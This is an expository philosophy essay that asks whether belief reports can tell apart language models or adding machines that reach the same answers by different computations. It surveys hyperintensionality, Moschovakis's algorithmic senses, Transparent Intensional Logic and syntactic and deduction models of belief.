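# Can belief reports distinguish language models that reach the same answers by different computations?

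## Belief reports, three grains of meaning, and two ways to add

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p", such as "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown". The clause beginning with "that", called the that-clause, gives what the believer takes to be true. Since an 1892 paper by the German logician Gottlob Frege, philosophers of language have argued over how the that-clause helps determine whether the report is true. People now make belief reports about computer systems too, which raises the further question of whether a report can be true of one system and false of another when both give the same answers and differ only in how they compute them.

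Two adding machines can reach the same answers by different computations. The first uses a table with 10,000 cells, one for each ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, it goes to row 36, column 59, and returns the number there, 95. The second adds column by column, as schoolchildren do. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, and returns 95. The machines are answer-equivalent over whole numbers from 0 to 99, meaning that they give the same answer to every question in that domain. The claim has to specify the domain because the table has no cell for 136 + 59, while column addition would still work. Suppose, then, that the second machine rejects any number above 99.

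Someone now says of each machine, "It believes that 36 + 59 = 95." Has she said the same thing of both? One reason to say yes is that the report leads a listener to expect the same behaviour from both machines, and both behave that way. One reason to say no is that their answers depend on quite different things inside. The table's answer depends on a single cell. If that cell is corrupted, the table gets 36 + 59 wrong but still gets the other 9,999 sums right, including 59 + 36. The column adder has no part specific to this sum. If the step that carries from units to tens breaks, the adder returns 85 for 36 + 59 and gets every other sum that needs this carry wrong too, for a total of 4,500 wrong answers out of 10,000.

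Whether a belief report can register a difference like that depends partly on how finely that-clauses distinguish one thing believed from another.

### Extension, intension and hyperintension

The extension of an expression is what it picks out in the actual world. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic*, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus. The extension of a sentence is its truth value, so "36 + 59 = 95" and "Paris is in France" have the same extension because both are true. Belief reports need a finer-grained notion of meaning, since a person can believe that Paris is in France and have no view about whether 36 + 59 = 95.

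An expression's intension is finer than its extension, because it is the function that gives the extension in every possible situation. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out this idea in 1947. "The evening star" is short for something like "the first heavenly body seen after sunset". In a differently arranged solar system, that body would not be Venus, and it might not be the last one seen before sunrise. So the two descriptions differ in intension although they share an extension.

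This stops working for arithmetic. Let W be the set of possible situations. "36 + 59" and "95" both pick out 95 in every member of W, so they have the same intension, the function that takes each situation to 95. The sentences "36 + 59 = 95" and "95 = 95" are both true in every member of W, so they also share an intension, the function that returns "true" everywhere. But a child who can read numerals and has not yet learned to carry can believe that 95 = 95 and doubt that 36 + 59 = 95. This would be impossible if "believes" were sensitive only to the intension of its that-clause.

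The problem extends well beyond sums. Some philosophers identify a proposition, the thing believed, with the set of situations in which it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* points out that on this view there is only one necessary proposition, so a five-year-old who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes that arithmetic is incomplete, a theorem of twentieth-century logic. The standard logic of belief, which descends from Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, has the same result. It counts a person as believing A when A is true in every situation that her beliefs leave open. Since 36 + 59 = 95 is true in every situation, both adding machines count as believing it, but so does the column adder with the broken carry, which returns 85. The theory therefore can't distinguish the broken adder from the working ones, or the two working ones from each other.

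This is why philosophers study hyperintensions, which are meanings fine-grained enough to differ between two sentences that are true in the same situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) sorts expressions by what can be swapped inside them without making a true sentence false. We can replace a sentence after "it is not the case that" with any other that has the same truth value, and a sentence after "necessarily" with any other that has the same intension. But replacing "95 = 95" with "36 + 59 = 95" after "she believes that" can make a true report false, so "believes" looks hyperintensional. The entry also gives an example from outside mathematics. A 40 per cent chance of getting a job is necessarily the same prospect as a 60 per cent chance of failing to get it, yet psychological work on framing suggests that people are more likely to apply if they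 hear the first description.

Some philosophers dispute this appearance. Robert Stalnaker, who identifies propositions with sets of situations, holds that the child's ignorance is about language, because she already believes the one necessary proposition but doesn't realise that "36 + 59 = 95" expresses it. David Lewis suggested that a person's beliefs come in fragments that do not all operate at once. He had once believed that a certain street ran east-west, that a railway ran north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel, without ever putting the three beliefs together. The encyclopedia entry questions whether either approach generalises, and its reasons seem good for arithmetic. A mathematician who wonders whether every even number above two is the sum of two primes understands the sentence. And people who fail to draw a conclusion have often considered all the premises together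 without seeing that the conclusion follows.

If belief is hyperintensional, we still need to say how fine its distinctions are. Meanings are commonly required to be coarser than wording, since "it's windy and rainy" and "it's rainy and windy" appear to say the same thing. By that standard, "36 + 59 = 95" and "59 + 36 = 95" presumably express the same belief. But the table has a separate cell for each and could get one right and the other wrong, and humans, whose reasoning is limited, also miss inferences this easy. Psychological realism therefore favours very fine distinctions, but letting different words express the same belief requires coarser ones.

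All of these are differences between sentences, which let one believer accept "95 = 95" and doubt "36 + 59 = 95". The adding machines are different believers, and we use the same sentence to report what each believes. A finer meaning for the that-clause can distinguish them only if that meaning is tied to the believer's route, the internal steps by which it gets from question to answer. One could accept every hyperintensional distinction above and still deny that meaning is tied to route.

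### Function, algorithm, implementation

A mathematical function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, so the two adding machines compute the same function. An algorithm is an abstract step-by-step method for computing a function, and one function can have many algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intensional logic gives a third way to add: to find x + y, start at x and count off the next y numbers. This method takes 59 steps for 36 + 59 but only 36 for 59 + 36, while the column adder takes the same number of steps in either order because it handles the same digits. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis treats algorithms as abstract mathematical objects, like numbers, and in some theories the meaning of an expression is a procedure of this sort.

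The physical implementation is whatever carries out the steps. If a clerk with a pencil does column addition and so does the chip in a pocket calculator, they share an algorithm but differ in implementation. Few people would want a belief report about a program to go from true to false because someone moved the program to a different make of chip. It is harder to decide whether a difference in algorithm should affect the report's truth.

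Even in the toy example, the two algorithms are not sharply distinct. The column adder also needs single-digit sums such as 6 + 9 = 15, and the obvious way to supply them is a small table with 100 cells, one for each pair of digits. In base 100, 36 and 59 are each a single digit, so there is only one column, and adding them means looking up one cell in a table of 10,000. The big table is therefore a limiting case of the column method. Anyone who says that the machines believe different things because one remembers and the other calculates needs to explain how large the table must be before calculating becomes remembering.

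### Language models and the senses of "same answers"

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples, without anyone writing the network's rules, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights then stay fixed while the model answers questions. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) outlines how the model produces text. The model turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, then revises these lists layer by layer, using information from other tokens through an operation called attention. It then computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text, and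 runs again on the longer text. In this way it continues "To be or not to" with "be", and "36 + 59 =" with "95", or with "9" and then "5" if its vocabulary splits numbers into digits.

That description doesn't determine how the model gets to 95. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it learned by predicting them. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. A model memorises some of its training text word for word, but it isn't just a very large lookup table, because it can memorise only a limited amount and it also produces text that its training data did not contain. For a given sum, it might recall the answer, carry digits, or use a method that isn't taught in school, and finding out which takes experiments on the trained network.

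Logits also bring out an ambiguity in "the same answers". The usual formula gives option *i*, with logit *zᵢ*, the probability

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose for simplicity that 95 and 85 are the only two. One model gives them logits of 9 and 2, another gives them 9 and 8.5. Both put 95 on top. But the probability of 85 is under 0.1 per cent in the first model and about 38 per cent in the second. If each model always outputs its highest-scoring option, this question will never tell them apart. If each draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the second will get the sum wrong nearly four times in ten.

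So answer-equivalence can mean the same top choice on every question or, more strictly, the same score for every option on every question. (Adding one constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two models can match in every probability and still differ in their raw scores.) The stricter sense is the one to use for testing whether a difference in computation alone can matter. Someone who says that the second model above believes less firmly that 36 + 59 = 95 is responding to a difference in outputs, and needs no view about inner workings to say so. Millière and Buckner report that Keeling and Street object even to this inference, because they see no reliable way to get from the probability of a string of tokens to a degree of belief in the claim it expresses.

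### Belief in the loose sense

Philosophers still dispute whether language models believe anything, so comparing what two of them believe may seem premature. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) urges caution with the words "knows", "believes" and "thinks", because they are philosophically loaded and applying them to language models encourages people to see the models as more human-like than they are.

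One way to avoid the dispute is to use a less demanding notion than belief. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble belief and desire because they represent how things are or set a goal, but that do not require a mind. His simplest case is a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The software writer Ben Congdon finds this kind of approach useful but too permissive. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked largely by turning the user's statements into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about the user. He thinks philosophers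 will eventually have to settle whether a model has a quasi-belief or a real one.

Perhaps they will, but we can compare two adders before then. A belief in the loose sense is a state that plays the role of belief in explaining what a system does, with no claim that the system has a mind. The word "state" matters because if a loose belief were only a pattern of answers, two systems that give the same answers would have the same loose beliefs by definition, and there would be no question of whether their beliefs differ.

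The state is easy to find in the table, where it is the number in row 36, column 59. The nearest thing in the column adder is the carrying rule together with the small table of digits, which are also used for thousands of other sums. The lack of a separate state for this sum need not rule out a belief. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at the moment, which in a neural network would be patterns of activation, from standing beliefs, which the weights would hold whether or not they were in use. Human standing beliefs often have no separate state either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on attitude reports gives the example of a person who most likely believed five minutes ago that there was no pink elephant in the room, though it is implausible that any particular brain state was devoted to that belief. If she believed that, the column adder can believe, in the loose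 sense, that 36 + 59 = 95 before anyone has asked it. It is harder to say whether it then has the same belief as the table, held in another way, or a different belief that the words "36 + 59 = 95" are too coarse to pick out.

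## Theories on which the meaning of a sentence is a procedure

Procedural semantics is a family of theories on which the meaning of an expression is a procedure for finding what the expression refers to or, for a sentence, whether it is true. Because these meanings consist of steps, they are the obvious candidates if the meaning of a that-clause is to be related to how the believer reaches an answer. They are finer-grained than intensions, since many procedures can lead to the same value. Whether their steps are related to the believer's steps depends on the details of the theory.

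### From Frege's sense to an algorithm

Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which contains a way of presenting the referent. "The first heavenly body seen after sunset" and "the last heavenly body seen before sunrise" both refer to Venus but present it in different ways. He also held that a sentence refers to its truth value and that its sense is a way of presenting that truth value. So "1 + 0 = 1" and "there are infinitely many primes" both refer to truth but differ in sense, a notion Frege never defined.

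The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested that sense might be related to reference "as a programme to its execution". On this view, someone who grasps the sense of "the largest prime below 100" has something like a program that would give her 97 if she ran it. Gareth Evans objected that there was little evidence of this view in Frege. He called it "ideal verificationism", because Dummett did not require that we be able to follow the procedures ourselves. The historical objection is not a problem for procedural semantics, which could be right about meaning even if Frege did not hold it. Allowing procedures that nobody can follow is a more serious concern.

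Moschovakis's *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value* (1994) gives Dummett's comparison a mathematical form. It models the sense of a sentence as the abstract algorithm that computes the sentence's truth value. Moschovakis calls this algorithm the sentence's referential intension, though it is much more fine-grained than an ordinary intension. He insists on "algorithm" rather than "program" because a program is a piece of text, which means nothing until someone interprets it. A program expresses an algorithm in the way that a sentence expresses its sense.

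Sentences in different languages can therefore have the same sense. Greek has a single word for the relation between two men whose wives are sisters. A Greek sentence that applies this word to the shipowners Niarchos and Onassis has the same sense as "Niarchos and Onassis married sisters", because both sentences require the same check. "Niarchos and Onassis were rivals" is also true, and its grammar is closer to that of the Greek sentence, but it requires a different check.

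### The algorithm for a sentence

Moschovakis explains the idea with this sentence of logic:

(∀x)(∃y)R(x, y) ∨ (∃z)Q(z)

The sentence means that either everything bears the relation R to something, or something has the property Q. For example, if the domain is a group of people, R(x, y) means "x has phoned y" and Q(z) means "z is ill", then the sentence means that either everyone has phoned someone or someone is ill. Its algorithm has four steps.

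1. Do Steps 2 and 4. If either returns "true", return "true". If both return "false", return "false".
2. Do Step 3 for each person x. If it returns "true" every time, return "true". If it returns "false" for anyone, return "false".
3. For the given x, check R(x, y) for each person y. If it holds for some y, return "true". If it holds for none, return "false".
4. Check Q(z) for each person z. If it holds for some z, return "true". If it holds for none, return "false".

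Suppose the group is Ann, Bob and Cy. Ann and Bob have phoned each other, Cy has phoned nobody, and only Cy is ill. Step 3 returns "true" for Ann and Bob but "false" for Cy, so Step 2 returns "false". Step 4 returns "true" because Cy is ill, and Step 1 also returns "true".

The algorithm is defined in terms of some basic operations, and it does not specify how to carry them out. To find out whether Ann has phoned Bob, one person might ask her and another might look at her phone bill, but either way this is a single check of R(x, y).

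This also explains why nobody has to be able to run the algorithm. If the domain is infinite and nothing in it is Q, a real machine never finishes Step 4. Moschovakis accepts this because he counts "some" and "every" among the given operations. We must already understand these words to understand the sentence, and the algorithm expresses that understanding as a computation. This seems right for a theory of meaning, since we understand the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), although no one knows whether it is true and no one could check all the numbers. But it also means that the procedure expressed by a that-clause can't in general be the one by which the believer reached the belief.

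To compare algorithms, Moschovakis needs a standard way of writing them. He breaks the sentence into parts that each contain one operation and gives names to the intermediate results:

P₁ ∨ P₂ where {P₁ := ∀(P₁₁), P₁₁(x) := ∃y P₁₁₁(x, y), P₁₁₁(x, y) := R(x, y), P₂ := ∃(P₂₂), P₂₂(z) := Q(z)}

We can read "where" much as in ordinary English. There are six parts, the head (P₁ ∨ P₂) and the five assignments in braces. The head is Step 1, P₁ is Step 2, P₁₁ and P₁₁₁ together are Step 3, and P₂ and P₂₂ together are Step 4. The functions these parts define form what Moschovakis calls a recursor, which he identifies with the algorithm.

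He later developed the theory for a richer formal language, designed to cover more of natural language. There Moschovakis, in *A logical calculus of meaning and synonymy*, works out the form of "1 + 5 = 2 × 3". The same rules give, for "36 + 59 = 95":

a = b where {a := t + f, t := 36, f := 59, b := 95}

The procedure is to take 36 and 59, add them, take 95, and check whether the two results are equal. For "95 = 95", the rules give "a = b where {a := 95, b := 95}", which has three parts instead of five. The theory therefore gives the two sentences different meanings, as the example of the child who can't yet carry requires.

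The algorithm for "36 + 59 = 95" contains no carrying and no table. It has a single part, t + f, that calls for addition, just as the earlier algorithm had a single check of who had phoned whom. One could spell addition out, since the 1994 theory allows a simple word to have a complex sense. In a set of lecture slides, Moschovakis (2014), in *What is an algorithm?*, gives an algorithm for doubling a number that contains this definition:

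p(x, y) = x if y = 0; otherwise p(x, y) = S(p(x, y − 1))

Here S gives the next number, so p adds y to x by counting up y steps from x. If "+" expressed this algorithm, counting would be part of the meaning of "36 + 59 = 95" for everyone who used the sentence, even people who add by carrying.

### What Othello, Petros and King George believe

Frege held that in "Othello believed that Cassio and Desdemona were lovers", the object of Othello's belief is the ordinary sense of the that-clause. Moschovakis's formal language had no way of referring to senses, so he could not say this directly. He instead treated belief as a relation to sentences, with a rule that anyone who believes a sentence also believes every sentence that expresses the same algorithm. The rule implies that Othello also believed that Desdemona and Cassio were lovers.

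Moschovakis's later account adds the situation in which someone speaks. He gives the example of his own belief that 9931 is prime. He did not believe it a year earlier, although the sentence meant the same then, and he came to believe it by doing computations. He had also come to believe that John loves Mary, but John had only met Mary that January, and Moschovakis's views about love had not changed. To separate these two kinds of change, he takes the object of belief to be a sentence's local meaning, which is its algorithm applied to a particular state. A state specifies the possible world, time, place and speaker, and whom names and pronouns refer to.

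Moschovakis tests this on a puzzle from the philosophers Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames. The novelist Walter Scott, in disguise, signs a book for King George, who points at him and says, "He is not Scott." In that state "he" picks out Scott, but on Moschovakis's account the King isn't denying that Scott is Scott. The whole meaning of "he", which picks out different people in different states, is part of the algorithm for "He is Scott." No part of the algorithm for "Scott is Scott" matches it, so the two algorithms differ. The King is wrong about who signed his book, but he hasn't contradicted himself.

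Petros is a Greek immigrant who proudly says that he lives in Los Angeles but, when asked about LA, insists that he does not live there. "Los Angeles" and "LA" refer to the same city in every state, and the calculus treats both as simple names, so they are synonyms and Petros affirms and denies the same thing. Moschovakis concludes that Petros does not fully know the language. His ideal speaker, an idealisation like the frictionless surface in physics, knows every true identity between simple expressions. This seems a serious drawback, because most people would report without hesitation that Petros believes he lives in Los Angeles and does not believe he lives in LA.

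The case also shows how the calculus would treat the adding machines. The calculus compares simple expressions only by what they pick out. Suppose we had two simple symbols for addition, and we taught one with a table and the other with instructions for carrying. Both would pick out the same function, so they would be synonyms despite the difference in method.

None of this defines "believes". Moschovakis admits that he does not know how to define the meaning of knowledge claims, and he argues that "know" can't be an ordinary word of his calculus. The calculus rewrites "John runs" as "j runs where {j := John}", so it would rewrite "I know that A" as "I know p where {p := A}". Here p stands for a truth value. Since I know that 1 + 1 = 2, "I know" would have to hold of the value true, and I would then know every truth.

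A set of course slides by Hamm and Moschovakis (2010), in *A logic of meaning and synonymy*, sketches a way out. They give the verb the parts of the that-clause's algorithm instead of its truth value. "Penelope thought that Ulysses was lost" becomes a relation between Penelope, the property of being lost, and Ulysses, with an index *s* on the verb to record how the parts fit together. The same recipe gives

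Believes*ₛ*(Ann, =, +, 36, 59, 95)

for "Ann believes that 36 + 59 = 95", if we leave out the state. They label this work in progress, and it leaves a good deal open. On their definition, someone claims what the listed parts make up if there is a sentence with those parts, arranged in that way, which the person claims. The definition therefore tells us which reports stand or fall together. It leaves it to the facts about the person whether any of them is true, and doesn't say which facts those are.

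### Transparent Intensional Logic

The Czech logician Pavel Tichý had already begun to think of meanings as procedures in the late 1960s. Marie Duží, Bjørn Jespersen and Pavel Materna set out the mature theory, Transparent Intensional Logic, in *Procedural Semantics for Hyperintensional Logic* (2010). Its procedures, called constructions, are abstract objects rather than notation, like Moschovakis's algorithms, but the notation follows their structure closely.

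| Construction | Notation | What it constructs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | x | whatever value we have assigned to x | x |
| Trivialization | ⁰X | X itself, with no further step | ⁰36 constructs 36 |
| Composition | [F X₁ … Xₘ] | the value of the function that F constructs, for the arguments that X₁ … Xₘ construct | [⁰+ ⁰36 ⁰59] constructs 95 |
| Closure | [λx₁…xₘ Y] | the function from values of the variables to what Y then constructs | [λx [⁰+ x ⁰59]] constructs the function that adds 59 |
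| Execution | ¹X | whatever X constructs | ¹[⁰+ ⁰36 ⁰59] constructs 95 |
| Double execution | ²X | what we get by running X and then running the result | see below |

A composition can fail to construct anything. For example, [⁰÷ ⁰36 ⁰0] has no result, because division is undefined for 36 and 0, but it is still a procedure. Someone can therefore try to divide 36 by 0, and a report that she is trying is about that procedure.

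Trivialization does most of the work in belief reports. Its X can be any object at all, including another construction. Let C be the construction that "36 + 59 = 95" expresses:

C = [⁰= [⁰+ ⁰36 ⁰59] ⁰95]

If we run C, we get the truth value "true". If we run ⁰C, we get C. (Double execution undoes this: ²[⁰C] first yields C, then runs it and yields "true".) We can now write "Ann believes that 36 + 59 = 95" as

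λw λt [⁰Believe*wt* ⁰Ann ⁰[⁰= [⁰+ ⁰36 ⁰59] ⁰95]]

The variables w and t range over possible worlds and times. The subscript on "Believe" applies the belief relation to a world and a time, since what Ann believes varies with both. The whole expression constructs a function from worlds and times to truth values, because whether Ann believes this is contingent. The small ⁰ before the long bracket makes C itself the object of Ann's belief. Without it, the composition would run C and relate Ann to "true" instead.

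This blocks the substitutions that caused trouble for intensions. Let D be [⁰= ⁰95 ⁰95], the construction that "95 = 95" expresses. C and D both construct "true", so we can replace C with D in "it is true that 36 + 59 = 95", where we run C. But ⁰C constructs C and ⁰D constructs D, which are different objects, so Ann can be related to one without being related to the other. We also can't replace [⁰+ ⁰36 ⁰59] inside the that-clause with ⁰95, or even with [⁰+ ⁰59 ⁰36], which takes the same numbers in the other order. Outside the that-clause, substitution works as usual, so if Ann is the manager, then the manager believes that 36 + 59 = 95.

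The theory has a second belief relation for reports that do not need such fine distinctions. It relates a person to a function from worlds and times to truth values, so it obeys the coarser rules for intensions. Reports of beliefs about arithmetic still need the finer relation.

Here too, addition is a single step, because ⁰+ constructs the addition function and contains no method for working out its values. We can refine a construction by replacing a simple part with a definition, as when we replace ⁰Prime with a construction of the numbers that have exactly two divisors. The result constructs the same thing by a longer procedure, but it is a new construction, so a report that uses it attributes a different belief.

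### Logic programs and operational meaning

Reinhard Muskens wanted to keep much of Moschovakis's theory but use simpler formal tools. In *Sense and the Computation of Reference* (2005), he starts from Richmond Thomason's earlier proposal that propositions are basic objects instead of sets of possible situations, so two propositions can be distinct even if they are true in the same situations. Muskens links propositions to their truth values with a logic program, which is a list of facts and if-then rules that a computer can search for an answer. The rules for "p and q" would be that it is true if p and q are both true, false if p is false, and false if q is false. The sense of a sentence is reflected in how the program finds its truth value.

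Both approaches can handle sentences about themselves. Let L be the sentence "It is not the case that L". Moschovakis reads this version of the liar paradox as a one-step algorithm that runs itself and returns the opposite of the result. The truthteller, T, is "It is the case that T", and its algorithm runs itself and returns the result unchanged. Neither algorithm ever returns anything, so neither sentence has a truth value. Their instructions still differ, which explains why we seem to understand two different sentences. Muskens's system also loops when he adds ingredients of the liar paradox to it.

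Shalom Lappin borrows a distinction from the theory of programming languages. The denotational meaning of a program is the function it computes, and its operational meaning is the process by which it computes that function. Moschovakis illustrates the difference with programs that put a list of words in alphabetical order. Bubble sort, merge sort and quicksort differ greatly in efficiency, but they have the same denotational meaning because, given the same list, they all produce the same ordered list. In *Curry Typing, Polymorphism, and Fine-Grained Intensionality* (2015), Lappin proposes understanding an expression's intension operationally and its extension denotationally. This gives him fine-grained meanings without possible worlds.

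Lappin applies the contrast between denotational and operational meaning to the expressions of a language. Of these proposals, his sounds most like a way to distinguish the two adding machines, which are a textbook case of programs with the same denotational meaning and different operational meanings. But "36 + 59 = 95" has an operational meaning only if something determines how the language evaluates "+", and the symbol alone does not determine whether that is by table or by carrying.

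### When two procedures are the same

A theory that makes procedures the objects of belief also needs a criterion for when two sentences express the same procedure, because that determines which belief reports can replace each other. Frege wrote to the philosopher Edmund Husserl in 1906 that logical analysis requires an objective criterion for recognising a thought as the same thought. But he also suggested in the letter that logically equivalent sentences express the same thought, which Moschovakis considers contrary to the whole spirit of Frege's 1892 paper.

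Moschovakis's own criterion compares algorithms part by part. Two algorithms are the same if their parts can be paired one to one, head with head, so that both parts in each pair define the same function once the names are matched. The order of the assignments does not matter. "p and q" has the same algorithm as "q and p", since "and" gives the same value in either order. "Not not p" has a different algorithm from "p" because it has two more parts, one for each "not", so the parts cannot be paired one to one.

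The same reasoning applies to sums. The algorithm for "59 + 36 = 95" contains f + t where the algorithm for "36 + 59 = 95" has t + f. These define the same function, so on this account the sentences are synonymous. In Transparent Intensional Logic they are not. The 2010 book's definition, procedural isomorphism, counts constructions as the same only if they differ in trivial ways, such as using y for x as a bound variable.

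| Pair of sentences | Moschovakis | Transparent Intensional Logic (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| "36 + 59 = 95" and "95 = 95" | different | different |
| "36 + 59 = 95" and "59 + 36 = 95" | same | different |
| "p and q" and "q and p" | same | different |
| "not not p" and "p" | different | different |
| "John loves himself" and "John loves John" | different | different |

The last pair may look odd, but Moschovakis points out that we have to find John twice to evaluate "John loves John" and only once to evaluate "John loves himself". For the sums, neither verdict is obviously right. It would be strange to report that Othello believed Cassio and Desdemona were lovers but did not believe that Desdemona and Cassio were. But a child who adds by counting on from the first number has to count further for 36 + 59 than for 59 + 36, and might easily lose count in only one of them.

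Two procedures can also differ in ways we would hardly notice in conversation. Moschovakis gives two ways to express "I am a descendant of Euclid". One algorithm starts with me and searches upwards, checking whether I am a child of Euclid or the child of one of his descendants. The other starts with Euclid and searches downwards, checking whether he is my father or the father of one of my ancestors. If I am a descendant, both return "true". If I am not, the upward search returns "false" only if there is a limit to how far back my ancestors go, and the downward search only if there is a limit to how many generations came after Euclid. Both limits surely exist, but the algorithms rely on different facts about the world.

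Moschovakis proves that, for any fixed interpretation of a language with finitely many basic operations, a mechanical method can always settle whether two expressions have the same algorithm. The method rewrites both expressions in standard form, tries every way of pairing their parts, and uses a finite "dictionary" of facts about the basic operations to check whether the paired parts agree. He concedes that such a dictionary may be hard to compile. So we can sometimes tell that two sentences express the same procedure even when nobody can carry it out. If a language allows sentences that refer to themselves, the task is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of dots and lines have the same pattern, which is a notoriously difficult problem.

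When Moschovakis wrote, it was still not known whether sameness of meaning is decidable for the later, richer language. He also reported a gap in his 1994 proof, which he said was easy to fill. He remarked that if sameness of meaning turned out to be undecidable, no human being could be an ideal speaker, even in principle. Hamm and Moschovakis later distinguished two kinds of synonymy. Expressions are logically synonymous if their parts match however we interpret the basic words, and logical synonymy is decidable. Referential synonymy can also depend on facts, such as C. L. Dodgson being Lewis Carroll, and they suspect it is undecidable.

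Perhaps we should not expect a single criterion of synonymy. Alonzo Church considered three. The strictest lets us rename variables and swap synonyms, an intermediate one also treats "John loves himself" and "John loves John" as synonymous, and the loosest treats all logically equivalent sentences as synonymous. In *If structured propositions are logical procedures then how are procedures individuated?* (2019), Duží argues that no criterion suits every kind of language, and instead offers a series of exact criteria ordered from finer to coarser.

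Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich go further in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009). They argue that no equivalence relation on programs correctly determines when two programs implement the same algorithm. Such a relation would be the natural way to make precise the usual view that an algorithm is more abstract than the programs that implement it. An algorithm would then be what all the programs in a class of equivalent programs have in common.

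The adding machines illustrate the difficulty of deciding when two machines have the same algorithm. If the column adder works in base 11 instead of base 10, its table of single-digit sums grows from 100 cells to 121, but its method otherwise stays the same. The base can be raised by one repeatedly in this way. In base 99, the only number in the domain that still needs two digits is 99 itself, so the machine looks up 9,801 of the 10,000 sums in a single cell. In base 100, it is the big table. If each machine has the same algorithm as the next, and sameness is transitive, then the column adder and the table have the same algorithm. To avoid this conclusion, we must either say that just one of the 90 changes of base produces a different algorithm, which seems arbitrary, or say that there are 91 different algorithms.

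Moschovakis does not see this as a reason to give up on algorithms. He says programmers know the difference between writing merge sort in one programming language and writing it in another, and he asks what they could mean if there were no such thing as the merge sort algorithm. But he does not claim that his criterion is the only reasonable one. He describes it as the strictest that fits his conception of algorithms. The loosest treats two algorithms as the same whenever they compute the same function, and there are many useful relations in between. In slides from 2014, he calls his own criterion "perhaps too fine". For example, it distinguishes a procedure that computes f(g(x)) directly from one that first stores g(x) under the name v and then computes f(v).

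Whether two procedures are the same also depends on which operations we take as given. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers replaces the larger number with the remainder on dividing it by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. A machine that finds remainders by long division and one that finds them by repeated subtraction follow the same procedure if taking a remainder counts as one operation, but different procedures if only subtraction is taken as given. Moschovakis notes that arithmetic built on counting up and down by one and arithmetic built on binary digits compute the same functions but have different algorithms.

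To give meanings to sentences, a theory can choose its own basic operations and its own criterion for when two procedures are the same. It then assigns each sentence a procedure based on the sentence's structure and the meanings of its words. For "36 + 59 = 95", the procedure is to add 36 to 59 and compare the result with 95, whether the belief report is about the table or the column adder.

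## Formal models that treat the believer as a program

Procedural semantics starts from the sentence, whereas researchers in artificial intelligence have started from the believer. They describe an agent as a program that stores sentences, draws inferences or answers queries, and then define when a belief report about that program is true. If any formal theory can distinguish believers that reach the same answers by different computations, one would expect it to be of this kind.

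This work responded to the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard logic, an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), accept this for some purposes. A designer analysing a network of computers can usefully say that a machine "knows" whatever its information implies, even if the machine never works it out. But a machine that has to act on its knowledge must first compute it, so what it can act on depends on its algorithms.

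### Sentences in an internal language

Moore and Hendrix (1982), in *Computational Models Of Beliefs and The Semantics Of Belief-Sentences*, approach belief reports through computational models of the psychology of belief. On this approach, a believer has a set of sentences in an internal language, and believing something is having the right sentence in the set. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, class the proposal as a "syntactic approach" and give this clause for such approaches:

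(M, w) ⊨ Kp if and only if p ∈ C(w)

M is the model, w is a possible situation, and C(w) is the set of sentences that the agent has in that situation. K stands for "knows", but the clause doesn't require p to be true, so it also works for belief. "Ann believes that 36 + 59 = 95" is true if Ann's set contains "36 + 59 = 95", or whatever corresponds to it in her internal language. Her set can contain "95 = 95" without "36 + 59 = 95", because the clause doesn't require the set to include the logical consequences of its members.

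Moore and Hendrix argue that other accounts of belief reports, especially those based on possible worlds, run into difficulties because they equate a sentence's truth conditions with what a competent speaker knows about its meaning. This diagnosis answers the possible objection that people understand belief reports without knowing anything about internal languages.

Two problems are avoided if a sentence's truth conditions can differ from what speakers know when they understand it. If they were identical, anyone who understood "95 = 95" and "36 + 59 = 95" would know the same thing about each, and it would be hard to explain why a child accepts only the first. Every competent speaker would also have to know the truth conditions of a belief report, so those conditions could not involve sentences in a language that nobody has seen. "This ring is gold" is an example of the difference, since it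 was true of some rings and false of others long before anyone knew which atoms gold is made of.

If Moore and Hendrix are right, the truth of a belief report can depend on facts that ordinary speakers don't know. So it could depend on how the believer reaches an answer, even though ordinary speakers have no idea how the adding machines reach theirs. But the diagnosis only allows for dependence on hidden facts, and doesn't specify which ones matter for "believes".

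### Beliefs that follow by the believer's own rules

A bare set of sentences doesn't explain why the agent has those sentences and not others. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, gives the agent an initial set of beliefs in an internal language and a deduction process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their logical consequences. Let B be the initial set, or base, and R the agent's rules of inference. The truth condition is then:

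"S believes that p" is true if and only if some series of steps allowed by R leads from B to p.

An agent can miss a consequence because its rules are incomplete. Suppose Ann's base contains "If it is raining, the match is off" and "The match is not off". Her only rule is modus ponens, which takes her from "if A, then C" and "A" to "C". To use it on the first sentence, she needs "It is raining", which she doesn't have. She derives nothing new, so Ann does not believe that it is not raining, although this follows from what she believes.

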